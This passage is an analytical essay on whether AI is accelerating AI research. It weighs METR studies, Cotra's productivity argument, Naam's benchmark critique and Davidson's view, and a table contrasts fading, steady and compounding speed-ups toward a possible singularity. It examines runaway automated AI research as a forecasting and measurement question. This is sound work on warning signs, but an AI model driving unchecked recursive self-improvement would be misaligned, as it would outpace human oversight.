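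The study that Salvaggio described went further, using "shadow evaluations" based on unpublished papers. The agents mostly failed at the parts of the work other than software. The design was good because the answers could not have been in the agents' training data, and the results were judged by the papers' own authors, who had just spent months on the same questions. Authors may undervalue approaches that differ from their own, but that would hardly explain why the agents ignored feedback.

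This tests whether AI can supply every kind of research labour. Runaway progress without people requires that, but doubling the pace of progress doesn't, because people can choose the questions while agents do the rest.

Another way to measure acceleration is to count discoveries instead of inputs. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush plotted public records of discoveries in several fields and looked for changes in slope. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports a sharp acceleration in finding software security flaws, some acceleration in mathematics, and nothing dramatic in optimisation, which means finding faster or more efficient methods. The mathematics finding is probably out of date, since OpenAI released its papers on more than 370 open problems two months later. The optimisation finding matters more here, because making programs more efficient is close to what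 the software loop needs. It seems to conflict with Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up, but the study covers only public discoveries, and a company that found a better way to train models would have good reason not to publish it.

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that benchmarks exaggerate what AI does at work. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. He calculates that, at 80 per cent success, the time horizon expected from the models' benchmark scores is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of rapid progress, are 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's.

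These ratios are hard to interpret because they compare different things. One side is extrapolated from tidy tasks, while the other comes from whatever staff happened to ask for, with much of the context missing. A large ratio can also mean a fairly short delay when growth is exponential. If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real work would lag the benchmarks by about 20 months and then follow the same curve. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, though four months is a short time to judge from.

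### From a speed-up to a runaway

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she argues that a doubling of overall progress means that researchers themselves have sped up far more. Her calculation has four steps:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If the growth of compute hasn't changed, software alone must account for the doubling, so it has to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast as before.
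2. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and experiments haven't sped up, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, the necessary gain might be about 10 times.
4. Anthropic staff say informally that their newest internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which is close.

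A tenfold gain in this sense is equivalent to giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day. That is far above Kwa's 2.5 in July, partly because the models had improved and partly because Cotra works backwards from the acceleration rather than forwards from code, as Kwa did. Her first three steps assume that AI labour caused the doubling, so they can't be evidence that it did. If reinforcement learning or more chips for experiments caused part of it, the figure of 10 shrinks quickly. Only the staff reports in the fourth step are independent, and METR's own trial showed that such reports can be very wrong.

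Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. This assumes that each gain in ability will keep speeding up research by enough to outpace the growing difficulty of the work, which a single doubling of the pace doesn't show. The doubling could be a one-time gain that lasts, or a temporary boost that fades as the easy ideas run out.

Suppose ability is rising by 30 points a year on some index, close to Anthropic's recent pace on its own index. The table compares three futures, in which the pace halves, stays the same, or doubles with every 30 points gained.

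| Months from now | Points gained if the speed-up fades | Points gained if the pace is steady | Points gained if the speed-up compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| 9 | 18 | 23 | 32 |
| 12 | 23 | 30 | 51 |

After three months, nobody could tell compounding from fading. METR had a year of scores and access to internal models, and the top of its confidence interval was still almost twice the bottom. Another year of measurements at that precision might be enough to distinguish the two cases, but a much shorter period would not. In the compounding case, the equation would reach a singularity after about 17 months, unless a minimum generation time or some other limit prevented it. Waiting a year would therefore use up most of the warning time.

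Davidson thinks the METR result is strong evidence for the first of the three links, from ability to labour, because AI's contribution to research rose so much for a moderate gain in ability. For the second, from labour to total effort, he thinks it counts only against the most severe view of compute bottlenecks, that extra labour would have achieved almost nothing. Bottlenecks could still appear a little later. The third link, from effort to ability, looks slightly stronger to him than before, because some of the recent progress was easier than expected. He now expects full automation of AI research sooner, but says that whether progress would then keep accelerating "could go either way". Even if it didn't, he expects automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, and he doesn't think society could cope with that.

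His reading of the second link holds only if the growth of compute has not accelerated. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also gave its researchers many more chips for experiments, the company has not yet shown that labour alone can speed up research. Anthropic could answer this by publishing how much compute it used for experiments each quarter, alongside staff numbers and benchmark scores. It would be evidence of compounding if research kept speeding up while staff and chips grew at their old rates. If research sped up only when the company bought more chips, the loop would depend on money and construction, and would be slower.

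An experiment inside a company would be better still. Yudkowsky once guessed how much Intel's engineers would have slowed down with ten-year-old computers. An AI company could measure the equivalent by restricting randomly chosen teams to last year's models and comparing how much they and the other teams improved the next one. Repeating this with each generation would show whether the advantage of the newest model was growing. The people who gain most from AI are the least willing to work without it, which spoiled METR's second trial and would be a problem here too.
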